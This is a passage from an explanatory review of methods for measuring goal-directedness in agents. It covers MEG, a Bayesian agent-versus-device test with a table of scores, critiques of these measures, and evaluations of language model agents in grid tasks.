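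The score also depends on where the agent spends its time. Suppose two agents have the same policy everywhere except at a fork at the start. One enters a maze, where each turn gives it a chance to show what it wants, and the other enters an empty hall, where all moves are equally good. Their scores can be very different, although they would behave identically if both were put in the maze or both in the hall. Testing an agent after deliberately changing its environment might help separate real goals from accidental ones, but MacDermott and colleagues leave this to future work.

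### Agents compared with devices

MEG compares a goal's predictions only with those of random choice. A ball on a smooth slope would get the maximum score for a utility that rewards low ground, because a random mover would seldom follow its path. But we can predict the path at least as well from gravity, so Dennett's criterion gives us no reason to ascribe a goal to the ball.

Orseau and colleagues make the missing comparison. They calculate how probable a recorded path is if the system is a *device*, which reacts to its input by a fixed rule, and how probable it is if the system is an *agent*, which pursues a goal. Giving both hypotheses a prior probability of one half, Bayes' rule yields

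P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended on its last move and the content of the square ahead. An agent took the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from random mistakes at an unknown rate. Both probabilities were averages over many possible devices or agents. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the lower number in each row means a better explanation.

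| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The results match what most people would probably say, but they depend on which agents and devices the observer allows. For the fifth row, Orseau and colleagues used agents that could change their goal. With agents that could not, the number was 92.1, and the triangle would have looked like a device. Baker and colleagues' participants also explained detours by a change of goal.

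The random path shows why a random-choice baseline is also useful. Orseau and colleagues' method gives a 92% probability that this triangle is a device, because the only other option is an agent. But assigning each move a probability of one in four gives 100 · log 4 = 138.6, which is better than the score for either the agent or the device.

Their agents also make mistakes by a different rule from MEG's. An agent takes a best action with some fixed probability and otherwise takes any other action, however bad. This rule would have described the erratic agents on the cliff exactly, but it would be a poor fit for an agent that took more care near the edge.

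To cover all possible devices, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. But a program can contain a planner and a goal, so any agent is also a device with a slightly longer description. They consider penalising slow programs, since planning takes a lot of computation. This penalty would not apply to the agent's planning, which could favour agents too much, so they propose an extra penalty on the agent's goal. Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device depends on the size of these penalties, which is why they call their definition of agency relative.

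### Objections and newer measures

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one of their examples, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. In another, the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. They argue that pursuing such a goal looks the same as random behaviour, and that whether the black-hole mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models it. But MEG is 0 in both cases because every policy has the same expected utility. This is reasonable for a measure of evidence, since nothing the mouse does could support either goal.

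Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. In the experiment, all three goals assign the same utility to each move and therefore get the same score. An observer could distinguish them by replacing the cheese with other food or feeding the mouse beforehand, as Cao and colleagues distinguish rewards with a second environment. Each test rules out some descriptions of the goal, but there are always finer ones to distinguish.

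Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that compete for the cheese while each watches the other. MEG's causal model cannot represent this mutual influence. One can treat the second mouse as part of the environment if its policy is fixed, but not if it adapts to the first mouse. Models for several agents exist, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly holds that one can usually interpret the same system as an agent in many ways. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, because they rely on Dennett's criterion and say that the score depends on the chosen variables. This dependence does not make the score arbitrary, because two observers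 who agree on the variables, the utility and the environment will compute the same number.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that needs no candidate goal. They take the probability of obtaining a policy by drawing a reward function at random and solving for a near-optimal policy, and divide it by the probability of drawing that policy directly at random. A single choice between two actions gives no evidence, since random rewards favour each action equally often. The evidence comes from patterns across states. In simulated problems with ten states, the best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, because random policies often do so even when an agent pursuing a reward would leave for a better state.

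They trained a classifier to distinguish language models fine-tuned on one random token per text from those fine-tuned on every token. They regard the first kind of training as similar to pursuing a rare, distant reward. The classifier also worked on models trained with a different dataset, so it detected a real difference in training. The experiment did not test the assumption that this difference has anything to do with goals.

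An agent may also score low because it lacks ability. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may want it badly but have a poor sense of smell, or it may smell perfectly but not care much. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) first measure the abilities that a task requires, then compare the agent's performance with the best it could have achieved with those abilities. An agent scores 0 if it performs at the level of chance and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. An agent that measures blocks inaccurately can therefore score 1 without building the tallest tower, if it does its best with the measurements it has. An agent that performs worse than chance scores below 0, as in the signed version of MEG.

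Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids towards a goal square. It chose optimal moves less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. In one set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Scoring the model only on reaching the goal would miss this, because both paths are optimal. Treating the choice of path as a single decision and scoring it on picking up the key gives about 0.06.

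Such a score could not explain why the model went for the key. It may have treated the key as valuable, or expected to find a door. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some that looked like mistakes on the real grid may have been sensible given the model's map. This gives an observer information about beliefs that MEG lacks. But knowing where the model locates the goal square does not establish that it wants to get there, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal states contain goals in a readable form. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned.
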